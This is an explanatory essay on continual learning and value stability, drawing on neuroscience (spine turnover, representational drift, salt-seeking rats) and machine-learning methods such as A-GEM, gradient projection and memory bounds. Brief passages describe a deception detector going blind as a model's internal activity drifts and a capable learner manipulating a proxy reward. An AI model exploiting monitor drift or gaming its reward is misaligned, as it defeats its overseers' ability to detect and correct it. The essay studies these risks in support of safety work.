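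Continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary backpropagation: after each example, it resets a small fraction of the less-used units to fresh starting values. In its developers' experiments, it seemed to maintain plasticity indefinitely. More recently, on a long series of memorization tasks, the learned controller in NeuMoSync outperformed methods designed to preserve plasticity.

Continual backpropagation isn't designed to prevent forgetting, and the way it chooses which units to reset could weaken a model's values. A unit that helps a model refuse a rare but dangerous request may look unused for thousands of examples, so the method might reset it. As with elastic weight consolidation, a designer could measure importance on a separate set of high-stakes cases and exempt the units that matter for those cases.

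### Closing on purpose

A designer could also make a network rigid deliberately, by training it on certain values first and then freezing the connections that hold them. This requires no stored examples or running record of each connection's importance, and later training can't overwrite the frozen connections.

It is hard to choose when a period of high plasticity should close. Suppose 90% of birds can fly, and a learner estimates that share by averaging what it sees. If the period closes after 10 birds, the estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and after 1,000 birds by about 1. Waiting improves the estimate but leaves it easy to change for longer. The effect of darkness on animals suggests closing after enough experience instead of at a set age. But more experience doesn't help if it is all biased in the same way. If all 1,000 birds are penguins, the learner will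 be very sure that birds can't fly.

After a period of high plasticity closes, mistakes learned during it are as hard to change as anything else learned then. In amblyopia, the adult brain keeps a poor arrangement it learned in childhood, and a child who learned to hide mistakes could keep that habit in the same way.

Reopening a period of high plasticity makes it possible to correct a mistake, but also to damage what was right. In the 2002 rat experiment, researchers could tell that the cortex had reopened because closing a healthy eye could once again harm its vision. What the learner learns depends on what happens while the period is open, and therefore on who controls the setting. A nurse who reopened her social learning to overcome a fear of admitting mistakes might become more honest if she spent that time with a good therapist, but less honest if she spent it among colleagues who reward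 silence.

The risk is smaller if the reopening is local. In the cats, the enzyme worked only within about 1.5 millimeters of each injection, whereas a swallowed drug reaches the whole brain, even if its effects on learning are selective. Engineers can choose which weights to unfreeze, but a value and the mistake they want to correct may depend on the same weights. In that case, the engineers would have to replay examples of the value while those weights are unfrozen.

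## Stable behavior on top of changing neurons and synapses

Freezing the weights behind a value is necessary only if the value depends on their exact settings. In brains, many connections last only weeks, and the neurons that respond to a given thing can change while the animal behaves as before. The question is how behavior survives these changes, and whether an artificial network could keep a value in the same way.

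### How long connections last

Researchers can watch dendritic spines, and the synapses on them, appear and disappear under a microscope. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, followed spines in living mice for up to 14 weeks. Hippocampal spines are packed so tightly that neighbors blur together in these images. When the researchers examined tissue slices with a sharper microscope, 29% of the apparent single spines were two or three spines. A blurred group disappears only when all its members do, so the 46% of apparent spines seen in every session over three weeks overstates how many individual spines lasted.

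After correcting for this, the team's best explanation was that no hippocampal spines were permanent and that they lasted about 10 days on average. At that rate, about 5% would remain after a month. When the team applied the same analysis to older data from the neocortex, about 60% of neocortical spines seemed stable over very long periods. This fits the idea of a temporary store in the hippocampus and a lasting one in the cortex, though the team could not rule out a small number of permanent hippocampal spines.

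Other estimates for the hippocampus vary. In *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018) used the sharper kind of microscope in living mice, and the review *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* puts the turnover at about 40% within four days. In *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, Rais and Wiegert (2026) followed 929 spines in awake mice over 16 days and found that 19.7% were present in every session. The 929 spines include some that formed during the study, so a larger share of the original ones survived.

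Rais and Wiegert also stimulated neurons that send signals to these spines. Most of the spines that responded did so in only one session, but the whole branch's response stayed about the same. Spines that responded were larger and lasted longer than the others, so strong connections seem to outlive weak ones.

### Drift during a learned task

*Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017) showed that neurons, like synapses, can change over time, taking on different roles. If each neuron kept the same role, turnover of synapses might not matter much. In the study, five mice ran through a virtual maze that began with white or black walls, and had to turn left or right at the end depending on the color. They did this almost perfectly for weeks while the researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links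 what an animal perceives to what it does.

For each neuron, the team modeled how its activity depended on the mouse's position, its running and the type of trial, then tested the model on other days. After about 20 days, a neuron was more likely to have lost or changed its role than to have kept it. Only about 7% kept a consistent role throughout. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for gradual changes in what neurons respond to while behavior stays the same. Neurons mostly stopped or started distinguishing the two colors, and rarely switched their preference from one to the other. These changes would weaken the signal to an old readout more than reverse it.

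The mice apparently needed this region for the task. When the researchers silenced it in other mice, correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after those mice had learned the task. The silencing may also have affected neighboring regions.

The team also trained a decoder, a program that infers the type of trial from neural activity. A decoder trained on one day still did better than chance more than a week later, but its accuracy fell steadily. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that high performance would probably require a readout that changes along with the neurons.

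Two of the mice then learned two new wall patterns each without getting worse at the old ones. The new patterns tended to recruit neurons that had recently responded to the familiar colors, but day-to-day drift did not speed up. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a brain can add new learning to neurons already in use without disturbing the old behavior.

### Drift in the smell cortex

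*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) found faster and more complete drift in the piriform cortex, which receives signals about odors. The researchers followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Responses to an odor at two times on the same day were nearly identical (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). The match fell to 0.52 after 8 days and 0.08 after 32. By then, a decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance.

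The team next paired one odor with a shock. The mice kept fleeing from that odor for the rest of the experiment, but their neural response to it drifted as fast as their response to neutral odors. Daily exposure to an odor did slow the drift, but only while the exposure continued. If we treat the activity of all the neurons as an arrow, the arrow turned by 0.4 degrees a day for an odor that the mice smelled every day and by 0.9 degrees a day for an unfamiliar one. When daily exposure stopped, the rate for the familiar odor rose to 1.0 degrees a day.

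This is weaker evidence than the maze study that behavior can stay stable while the neural code drifts, because the mice may not have relied on the piriform cortex to recognize the odor. Schoonover and colleagues point out that the olfactory bulb, an earlier stage of odor processing with stable responses, also sends signals to several other regions.

### Neurons that stay the same, and behavior that does not

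Some neurons keep their roles for weeks or months. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses to odors over months. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* found that neurons in the motor cortex and striatum of rats kept the same relation to movement for at least 20 days, and *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* found stable activity in mouse motor neurons in weeks 7 to 13 of training. Results from monkeys conflict. According to *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, some groups saw drift in the motor cortex and others saw much less, partly because noise in the recordings can look like drift.

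Driscoll and colleagues suggest that regions close to the senses or muscles need more stability than regions that form associations. Closeness to the senses can't be the whole explanation, because responses in the piriform cortex drift even though it is only one step from the olfactory bulb. Schoonover and colleagues suspect the cause is the piriform cortex's wiring, which lacks the orderly maps that hold responses in place in the visual cortex.

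Some apparent drift may also come from changes in the animal's behavior. A mouse that still turns the right way may be running differently or paying less attention, and *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* argues that such changes can alter neural responses. For the preprint *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who looked at some of the same pictures repeatedly over two to four weeks. Their gaze patterns differed more between sessions that were further apart in time. The study measured gaze, not neural activity, so it shows a possible cause of drift but not how much drift that cause explains.

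Changes in behavior probably don't explain all of the drift. In the maze study, activity differed much less between the trials with the most and least similar behavior than it did over weeks. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* measured the position, speed and force of mice in a maze, and found that drift was equally strong everywhere in the maze rather than concentrated where behavior had changed. Unmeasured changes, for example in attention, could still contribute. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism for drift that doesn't require synapses to change.

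### How behavior can hold

One explanation is redundancy. If 100 connections contribute equally to a response and each varies independently by 50%, their total varies by only 5%, because most of the variations cancel out. This could explain why the branches in Rais and Wiegert's study responded steadily although single spines did not. But redundancy only delays the effect of changes that accumulate. If 5% of the neurons still carrying a signal drop out each week, and the readout doesn't use their replacements, about half the signal is gone after 14 weeks.

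Behavior can also hold if the changes go in directions that the readout ignores. In the two-weight network, the old item (1,1) has the output w1 + w2. Any move along the direction (1,−1) raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, so the output stays at 1:

| w1 | w2 | Output for old item (1,1), target 1 | Output for new item (1,0), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
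| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mathematicians call the set of changes that leave an output unchanged its null space. Here it includes both drift that would not affect the old item and the path to (0, 1), where the network has also learned the new item.

Larger networks have much more of this freedom. If a readout adds up the activity of 1,000 neurons, only one direction of change out of 1,000 affects it, and a random change typically has only about 3% of its size along that direction. Drift in the mouse parietal cortex seems to stay in harmless directions far more than random drift would, according to *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020), but a significant part of it still degraded a fixed readout.

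A readout that keeps adjusting could correct the remaining error. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 0.1 to a total, and the readout outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5. If one neuron falls silent, the total is 0.9 and the output is still "yes". The readout can then use its own output as the target and give more weight to the other nine neurons, and to any new neuron that has become active. But if six neurons fall silent before it adjusts, the total is 0.4, the output is "no", and adjusting toward that output makes the mistake permanent.

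Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that a readout that adjusts to drift can stay more stable if the drift comes in abrupt jumps that affect a few cells at a time. The readout can then use the other cells as a reference because their activity remains mutually consistent. If every cell changes slightly at once, it has no such reference. In recordings from the parietal and visual cortex, drift did not look like a steady accumulation of small random steps. This makes such a readout plausible, but doesn't show that the brain has one.

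Sometimes the neurons adapt to the readout instead. In the experiments in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, brain activity directly controlled a device through a fixed readout of a stable set of neurons. The relation between neurons and behavior changed during learning, then became stable. A fixed readout can therefore work if it provides feedback that the neurons can learn from.

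### Steering updates away from old learning

Engineers use the null space deliberately in gradient projection methods, which remove the part of each training update that would disturb old learning. The methods differ in how they identify that part.

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores a few examples from each earlier task. At each step, it checks whether the update would raise the error on any task's stored examples. If so, it uses the closest update that would not. This means solving a small optimization problem at each step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaces the separate checks with one check on a random batch from all the old tasks, which makes the method orders of magnitude faster. Let u be the change that the new task calls for and v the change that the stored examples call for. If u·v, the sum of the products of their entries, is negative, the two conflict,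 and A-GEM uses

u − (u·v / v·v) × v

This removes the part of u that opposes v. If u and v don't conflict, u stays the same, so new learning can also improve performance on old tasks.

A-GEM only partly succeeds on the two-weight example. At (0.5, 0.5) the old item has no error, so v is zero and nothing restricts the first step. At a learning rate of 0.5, w1 falls to 0.25 and the old item's output falls to 0.75. Reducing the error on the stored example now requires raising both weights, while reducing the error on the new item requires lowering w1. A-GEM removes the conflict, and from then on the weights move along (1,−1) until they reach (0, 0.75). The new item's output is then correct, but the old item's output stays at 0.75 because A-GEM prevents further damage without repairing the damage from the first step. With a learning rate of 0.05, the old item's output would end at 0.975.

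*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) presents another approach, which keeps new updates from overlapping with old inputs. Each update to a layer of weights is a sum of errors multiplied by inputs. If an update has no overlap with any old input, the layer responds to those inputs exactly as before. The method therefore stores the main directions of each layer's old inputs and removes them from every new update. In the two-weight network, the protected direction is (1, 1), whether or not the old item has an error. The first step moves the weights to (0.375, 0.625), and further steps lead to (0, 1), while the old output stays at 1. The weights after each step match those after each round of replay, but the method doesn't practice the old item.

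Results on harder problems depend on what the network has to do. In the CIFAR-10 test by Buzzega and colleagues, A-GEM with 200 stored images reached 20.0% accuracy when the network had to choose among all ten classes. This was barely better than no protection and less than half the accuracy of ordinary replay with the same number of images. When the researchers supplied the pair of classes each image came from, A-GEM reached 83.9%, still below replay. In this test, stored images were evidently more useful for practice than for checking updates.

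### When the free directions run out

Each protected direction leaves less room for new learning. In the two-weight network, the inputs (1,1) and (1,0) together span every direction. If both are protected and a third item arrives, such as (0,1) with target 0.5, projection removes the whole update, and the output for that item stays at 1 however long training lasts. Replay would at least reach a compromise among the three items.

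A layer with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 directions. If each task takes up 50 new ones, the layer is full after 20 tasks. Gradient Projection Memory protects only the directions whose importance passes a threshold. A looser threshold leaves more directions free for new tasks but allows some damage to old learning. A-GEM doesn't become rigid in the same way, because old items with no error don't restrict the next step, but it loses some old learning as a result. Both methods still face the stability–plasticity dilemma once the network has no unused directions left.

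### What this means for values

A learner can keep a value while its weights change. A nurse's neurons and synapses can change over her career, but her honesty is stable if she keeps telling patients about her mistakes. Comparing a network's weights before and after training is therefore a poor test of whether it has kept a value.

But changing the weights in a given direction is safe only for the cases that someone has protected, so projection, like replay, leaves untested cases exposed. A-GEM adds another risk because it checks only the average error on stored examples, which lets the error on one kind of example rise if the error on others falls. A language model could become worse at refusing dangerous requests while its average score on the stored examples held steady. GEM would be safer here because it checks each task separately, provided refusals counted as a separate task.

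Drift can also make it harder to monitor a learner's values through its internal activity. Suppose a developer trains a detector to recognize deception from a language model's internal activity, then trains the model further. The further training can shift that activity, and the unchanged detector may then miss deception it would once have caught. To recalibrate the detector, the developer needs new examples whose honesty they have checked in some other way. Training the detector on its own classifications works only while most of them are still correct.

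Rarely used values get few such corrections. In the smell cortex, daily exposure to a smell slowed the drift, but learning to fear the smell did not. Nobody has tested whether the neural codes behind values behave similarly. If they do, an important commitment that comes up once a decade would drift as fast as a trivial one, unless something like replay reactivated it in between.

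## A fixed evaluator beside a learner that changes

Correcting a value that has drifted requires a standard that hasn't drifted with it. Replay and weight protection use the learner's old examples, answers or weights as that standard. Another design puts the standard in a separate evaluator, which scores what the learner does and stays fixed during ordinary learning.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, usually works this way. After each action the program receives a reward, a number that a fixed formula calculates. It uses the rewards to adjust its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and its value estimates, which forecast how much reward will follow a situation. (A value estimate is only a forecast, not a value such as honesty.) A common method, temporal-difference learning, updates the forecasts like this:

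new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + γ × estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy and the estimates can change completely during training while the reward formula stays the same.

The two-weight network shows what this buys. Training on the new item, (1,0), took the weights to (0, 0.5) and halved the answer to the old item, (1,1). If a separate evaluator still registers that (1,1) should give 1, the next appearance of (1,1) produces an error of 0.5. One step at a learning rate of 0.5 then moves the weights to (0.25, 0.75), and the old answer is 1 again. The evaluator needs no stored examples, but it can only score cases that come up. (A reward would also take longer than this, because it scores an answer without giving the right one.)

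### Innate evaluators in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that brains have a similar division. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the hippocampus. It starts life with no useful knowledge. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus (a small region that regulates hunger, thirst and other bodily needs), forms a Steering Subsystem. Its circuits produce innate reactions and supply the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

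Byrnes keeps the two apart because, he argues, genes can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent a given thing, so they can't wire a reaction to those neurons. A mouse that flees from a dark shape growing overhead needs a simple detector in the brainstem, but that kind of detector could hardly recognize a debt or a concealed medical error. In his account, the wish to behave ethically depends on innate social drives such as sympathy, which somehow become attached to learned concepts.

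Experiments on hunger show how an innate circuit trains the rest of the brain. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of mice just before offering them food. The mice came to prefer the flavors and foods that followed the stimulation, and a single pairing was enough to make them overeat that food later.

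### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An innate evaluator can also change behavior without new learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signaled a squirt into the mouth of water about three times as salty as the sea, another signaled sugar water, and a third signaled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

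The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared with no liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it came out, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers stayed the same. A few days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats found the salt lever much less attractive, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution since the day of the test.

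Temporal-difference learning can't produce this result. Suppose the salty taste had counted as −1, and the estimate for the lever was −1 after training. With no liquid, each appearance of the lever brings a reward of 0, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate goes from −1 to −0.5 to −0.25. It can never rise above 0, but the rats were attracted to the lever before the first trial ended.

Robinson and Berridge suggest that the rats remembered the taste the lever stood for, and that their brains valued this taste afresh according to the state of the body. In the formula they use, leaving out later rewards,

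attraction = remembered reward + log κ

where κ is 1 in the normal state and rises with the need for salt. If the remembered reward is −1 and κ rises to 10, the attraction goes from −1 to about 1.3. The formula alone doesn't explain why only the salt lever became attractive. *Reward Bases* presents a model that does, because it keeps a separate forecast for each kind of reward and weights the forecasts by current need. The lever goes on predicting one unit of salt, and only the weight on salt changes, say from −1 to +1.

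So the evaluator can follow a fixed rule, "salt is good when the body lacks it", while the value it assigns to the same lever reverses overnight. In earlier studies, however, salt-deprived rats did not take up actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. It seems that a cue can become attractive at once, while choices that rely on remembered outcomes change only after new experience.

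The brain mechanism is uncertain too. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) gave rats salt solutions and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. The rats responded eagerly only when they were short of salt. As some of the rats got enough salt, their dopamine responses dropped sharply, just before their behavior changed. This timing suggests that dopamine caused the change, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the same region left the appetite for salt intact.

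### Experience can change the evaluator

Byrnes's account faces the objection that the hypothalamus learns. Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, let male mice fight intruders on five consecutive days. Most of the 138 mice became more aggressive, and the increase lasted up to three months, the longest period tested. Synapses onto hypothalamic neurons that trigger attack had become stronger. Artificially strengthening these synapses increased the effect of the training, and weakening them reduced it, so the change probably helped cause the increased aggression. About 23% of the mice did not respond to the training. These mice had less testosterone than the others, and giving them more made them respond.

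Experience can also change which hypothalamic neurons respond, not only how strongly they do. According to *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, male and female intruders activate overlapping groups of hypothalamic neurons in inexperienced male mice. The groups separated as the mice gained social and sexual experience, but not in mice that could only investigate the intruders. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a review, concludes that experience constantly updates the responses of these neurons. In *The cognitive (lateral) hypothalamus*, Melissa Sharpe (2024) says that the neighboring lateral hypothalamus is critical for learning which cues predict food, and that it opposes learning about irrelevant ones.

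Byrnes replies that by "learning from scratch" he means something narrower than plasticity, which also covers an innate circuit with one adjustable setting. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article that takes the same view of the brain, also grants that the steering subsystem has some plasticity. Byrnes's distinction accounts well for the fighting mice, whose attack circuit was in place before they ever fought, but less well for Sharpe's findings, because learning what predicts food is the other subsystem's job.

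Even one adjustable setting is a problem for keeping values stable, though, because an evaluator can't keep its original standard if the learner's behavior keeps changing that standard. In the fighting mice, fighting changed the circuit that drives it, and the changed circuit produced more fighting.

### When the learner pursues something else

Even an evaluator that never changes can train a learner to want the wrong thing. Suppose a nurse learns from experience which conversations with patients go well. In the two-weight network, let x1 mean that the patient is grateful and x2 that the patient has heard the truth about a mistake. The output is her estimate of how good the conversation was. The old item, (1,1), is then a grateful patient who knows the truth, and the new item, (1,0), is a grateful patient who doesn't. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), full training gives these weights:

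| What the reward depends on | Conversations in training | w1 (gratitude) | w2 (truth) | Estimate for gratitude without truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1,1) only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truth | (1,1) and (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gratitude | (1,1) and (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the evaluator is right, and so is every estimate the nurse has been able to check. But gratitude and truth always occurred together, so she has learned to value each of them half as much as the pair. Similarly, the food that the mice overate had merely coincided with the stimulation of their hunger neurons. More varied experience corrects the nurse's values, as the second row shows, provided the evaluator also scores the conversations in which she hides a mistake.

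In the last row, the reward depends on the wrong thing, and more experience makes the nurse worse. De Blanc (2011) objects to reward signals for this reason in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The designer cares about changes in the world, but the signal is only a proxy for them, and a capable learner may find ways to manipulate it. De Blanc would rather define the goal directly in terms of the world.

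### When the evaluator's categories stop fitting

A goal about the world has to refer to things in the learner's model of the world, and learning can replace that model. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them. The agent can't pursue its goal until it has translated the goal into the new model's terms. Philosophers call the set of things a model contains its ontology, and De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

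In his worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four squares, and its goal makes the square at the right end worth 1 and the others worth 0. The agent then discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the four-square and five-square models that lets each predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The second row below shows how the best translation from ten searches pairs the squares. The agent calculates a new square's worth by multiplying the worth of each matching old square by the probability of the match and adding the results.

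| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Worth, if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worth, if the goal was the second square | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The translation preserves De Blanc's own goal, which is to reach the right end. The last row shows the same translation applied to a different goal. There the agent treats the middle square as half as good as the second, though nothing in the original goal supports this. If the second square mattered because it had a window, the middle square is worth 1 or 0, depending on whether it gets the light. The translation can't determine which, because it matches squares by how they fit into the agent's predictions, not by why one was worth reaching. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt, and it takes too much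 computation for large models.

People's values have the same problem. Suppose a nurse has a rule of telling patients about her mistakes. Over the years she learns that most errors come from staffing, labeling and software as well as from whoever gave the dose, until hardly any mistake seems wholly hers. Her rule is the same, but it now applies to very few errors. A fixed readout of drifting neurons has a similar problem, except that only the neural code changes, not the learner's beliefs about the world.

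A goal defined on raw inputs avoids the crisis, since the inputs keep the same form whatever the learner comes to believe. The salt circuit is close to this because it depends on taste and body chemistry, which a rat's beliefs about salt don't affect. But such a goal is again a stand-in, with the weakness de Blanc objects to. No sense organ detects honesty, so a designer who wants a learner to value it has to choose between a signal the learner may game and a concept the learner may stop using as its understanding of the world changes.

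### Standards written down outside the learner

People also keep standards outside themselves, in professional codes. AI developers similarly write constitutions, documents that set out how a language model should behave. During training, a model can score answers against a constitution, making the document part of the evaluator.

No written standard is complete, whether it is a formula or a code of rules. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex and too implicit for anyone to capture in a mathematical function. On this view, an organism has many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. Complexity alone would only make the function long, but the implicit part is a greater obstacle because nobody can write down a standard they are unaware of applying.

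Whatever does get written down is well preserved. A note that the answer to (1,1) is 1 would survive the training that halved the network's own answer, and anyone could use it to retrain the network. Changes to a text are also easy to see by comparing two versions. But a text preserves only the content of a value, so the nurse could recite her code word for word after she had stopped caring about it.

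The written code also has to be interpreted, usually by the learner that has changed. For example, "Tell patients about mistakes" doesn't specify whether a wrong dose suggested by software counts as the nurse's mistake. She has to decide that using her current concepts, so she can interpret the rule as requiring less at fifty than it did at twenty-five, and she may believe she has followed it all along. Adding decided cases to the code makes such a shift easier to catch. If she now decides one of them differently, either her interpretation has changed or the original verdict was wrong, but she can't determine which from the code.

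A separate evaluator that stays fixed could interpret the learner's written principles. An old copy of a language model, for example, would interpret its constitution exactly as it did before further training. But it would lack whatever the newer model has learned since, so it would be least reliable on new kinds of cases, where the newer model most needs checking.

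## What theory says no continual learner can do

Replay buffers, importance weights and old copies of a model all store information from earlier learning. Theorists have asked how much information a learner must store to forget nothing, and how hard it is to find model weights that suit everything it has learned.

### Staying inside every task's acceptable set

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, start from a yes-or-no test of whether a network does a task well enough, such as whether its average error stays below a limit. A task's acceptable set is all the weight settings that pass its test. A learner never forgets if, after every task, its weights lie in the intersection of the acceptable sets of all the tasks so far.

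In the two-weight network, the settings that fit the old item, (1,1) with target 1, are those on the line w1 + w2 = 1. The settings that fit the new item, (1,0) with target 0, are those on the line w1 = 0. The two lines cross at (0, 1), the only setting that fits both items.

Now add a third item, (0,1) with target 0, which accepts only settings with w2 = 0. Any two of the three lines still cross, but no point lies on all three, so the intersection is empty and the network has to get something wrong:

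| What the network keeps | Weights | Old item (target 1) | New item (target 0) | Third item (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new items | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old and third items | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New and third items | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A compromise | (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The old output falls short of its target by 1 − w1 − w2, and the other two outputs exceed theirs by w1 and w2. These errors always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more, whatever the training method. If an output only has to be on the right side of 0.5, the compromise passes all three tests, so the intersection is no longer empty.

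A larger network can also remove the conflict. With a third weight that multiplies x1·x2, the weights (0, 0, 1) fit all three items exactly. But extra weights would not help if the third item had been (1,1) with target 0, because an earlier item has the same input with target 1.

Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, measured contradictions of this kind. He trained networks alternately on two sets of answers to the same 128 inputs, where the sets disagreed on a fraction r of the inputs. He scored each set from 0 to 1 and proved that the distance from a perfect score on both is at least

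√2 × (1 − 2^(−r))

This minimum is 0.41 when half the answers disagree and 0.71 when all of them do. A network at the minimum gives each answer a probability of one half wherever the sets disagree. Over 9,720 training runs, the amount of disagreement explained 94% of the variation in the distance, measured on a logarithmic scale. In a smaller check, networks with up to 16 times as many parameters did no better.

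### Why finding such weights can be hard

Even if the intersection isn't empty, finding a point in it may take too long. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that a learner that could always find such a point could also decide whether two acceptable sets overlap. For some families of sets, this decision is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a practical amount of time.

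The proof assumes that the tasks can produce every polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions) or every member of another family of shapes, called tropical hypersurfaces. It also concerns the worst case, so ordinary sequences of tasks may be much easier.

Knoblauch and colleagues say the problem is NP-hard even for a linear model whose error on each example must stay within a limit. This example is doubtful because each limit is a pair of linear inequalities, and finding weights that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently. The claim is more plausible for networks with hidden layers, whose sets of acceptable weights have more complicated shapes. But a learner that received all the data at once would have to find a point in the intersection of the same sets, so this difficulty does not come from learning one task after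 another.

### What the learner has to remember

The need for memory comes from learning in sequence. After learning the old item, the two-weight network is at (0.5, 0.5). If it stores only those weights, it has no record that (0, 1) would also have kept the old answer. A later task might be solvable only at (0, 1), or only at (0.3, 0.7), so the network has to store the whole line of weights that give the old answer.

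Knoblauch and colleagues generalize this by grouping together settings that every possible task would judge alike. A learner has perfect memory, in their sense, if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group that all the tasks so far accept. They prove that a learner that never forgets needs perfect memory under three conditions:

- Some finite series of tasks can narrow the choice down to any one group.
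- The learner's record contains only settings that are still acceptable.
- The record never regains a setting it has dropped.

If a single task can narrow the choice down to any one group, the last two conditions are unnecessary.

Perfect memory in this sense doesn't require a record of every experience. The line w1 + w2 = 1 takes three numbers to store, and practicing the old item a thousand more times wouldn't increase that. Knoblauch and colleagues also say their theorem explains why replay has outperformed importance penalties in comparative studies. The theorem fits those results, but it concerns only learners that forget nothing, so it doesn't predict how much a learner with an approximate memory would forget.

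*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) describes a learner that keeps every setting that solves the tasks so far, then narrows this set with each new task to the settings that do best on it. The paper assumes that at least one setting solves every task perfectly. Under that assumption, the learner never forgets and ends with the same solutions as training on all the tasks together. The assumption also avoids the NP-hardness result, because the learner no longer has to find out whether such a setting exists.

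In linear regression, the ideal learner needs to store only one solution and the directions in which the weights can move without changing any earlier answer. After learning the old item, the two-weight network would store (0.5, 0.5) and the direction (1, −1). Learning the new item moves the weights along that direction to (0, 1) and leaves no free direction, so the network has less to store as it learns. Peng and colleagues call their learner ideal because no one can yet find the whole set of solutions for deep networks.

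The third item violates their assumption. By then the ideal learner has only (0, 1) left, so it stays there and fails the third item, just as gradient projection gets stuck once it runs out of free directions. If the third item had come before the new item, the learner would have ended at (1, 0) and failed the new item instead. The ideal learner always keeps what it learned first when items conflict. Ordinary training on the three items in sequence ends at (0, 0), which fits the last two but not the first, while joint training ends at the compromise.

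### When memory grows with the number of tasks

The memory a learner needs can grow even if one rule fits every task. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove that for some sets of possible rules, a learner that goes through k tasks once needs memory of at least

constant × k·d·b / ε bits

Here b is the number of bits in one example, ε is the error allowed on each task, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rules are. Writing down a rule that fits every task would take only about d·b bits.

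A simplified version of their proof shows why the learner needs so much more memory. The learner faces k drawers full of items, a few of them marked. Each of the first k tasks shows it the marked items in one drawer, all labeled 1. The last task shows it many unmarked items from one of the drawers, all labeled 0. A short rule fits all the tasks by giving every item a 1 except the unmarked ones in that drawer. But the learner doesn't know which drawer that is until the last task, so it has to remember which items are marked in every drawer. It can't memorize the unmarked items from the last task instead because there are too many of them.

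Going through the tasks more than once sharply reduces the memory needed. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs roughly (k/ε)^(2/c) × d·b bits. For k = 1,000 tasks and an allowed error of ε = 1%, a single pass can require about 100,000 times d·b, while ten passes need about 10 times d·b, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues conclude that replay may be the most promising approach. The result also suggests that a learner that keeps meeting similar situations needs less memory than one that meets each situation once.

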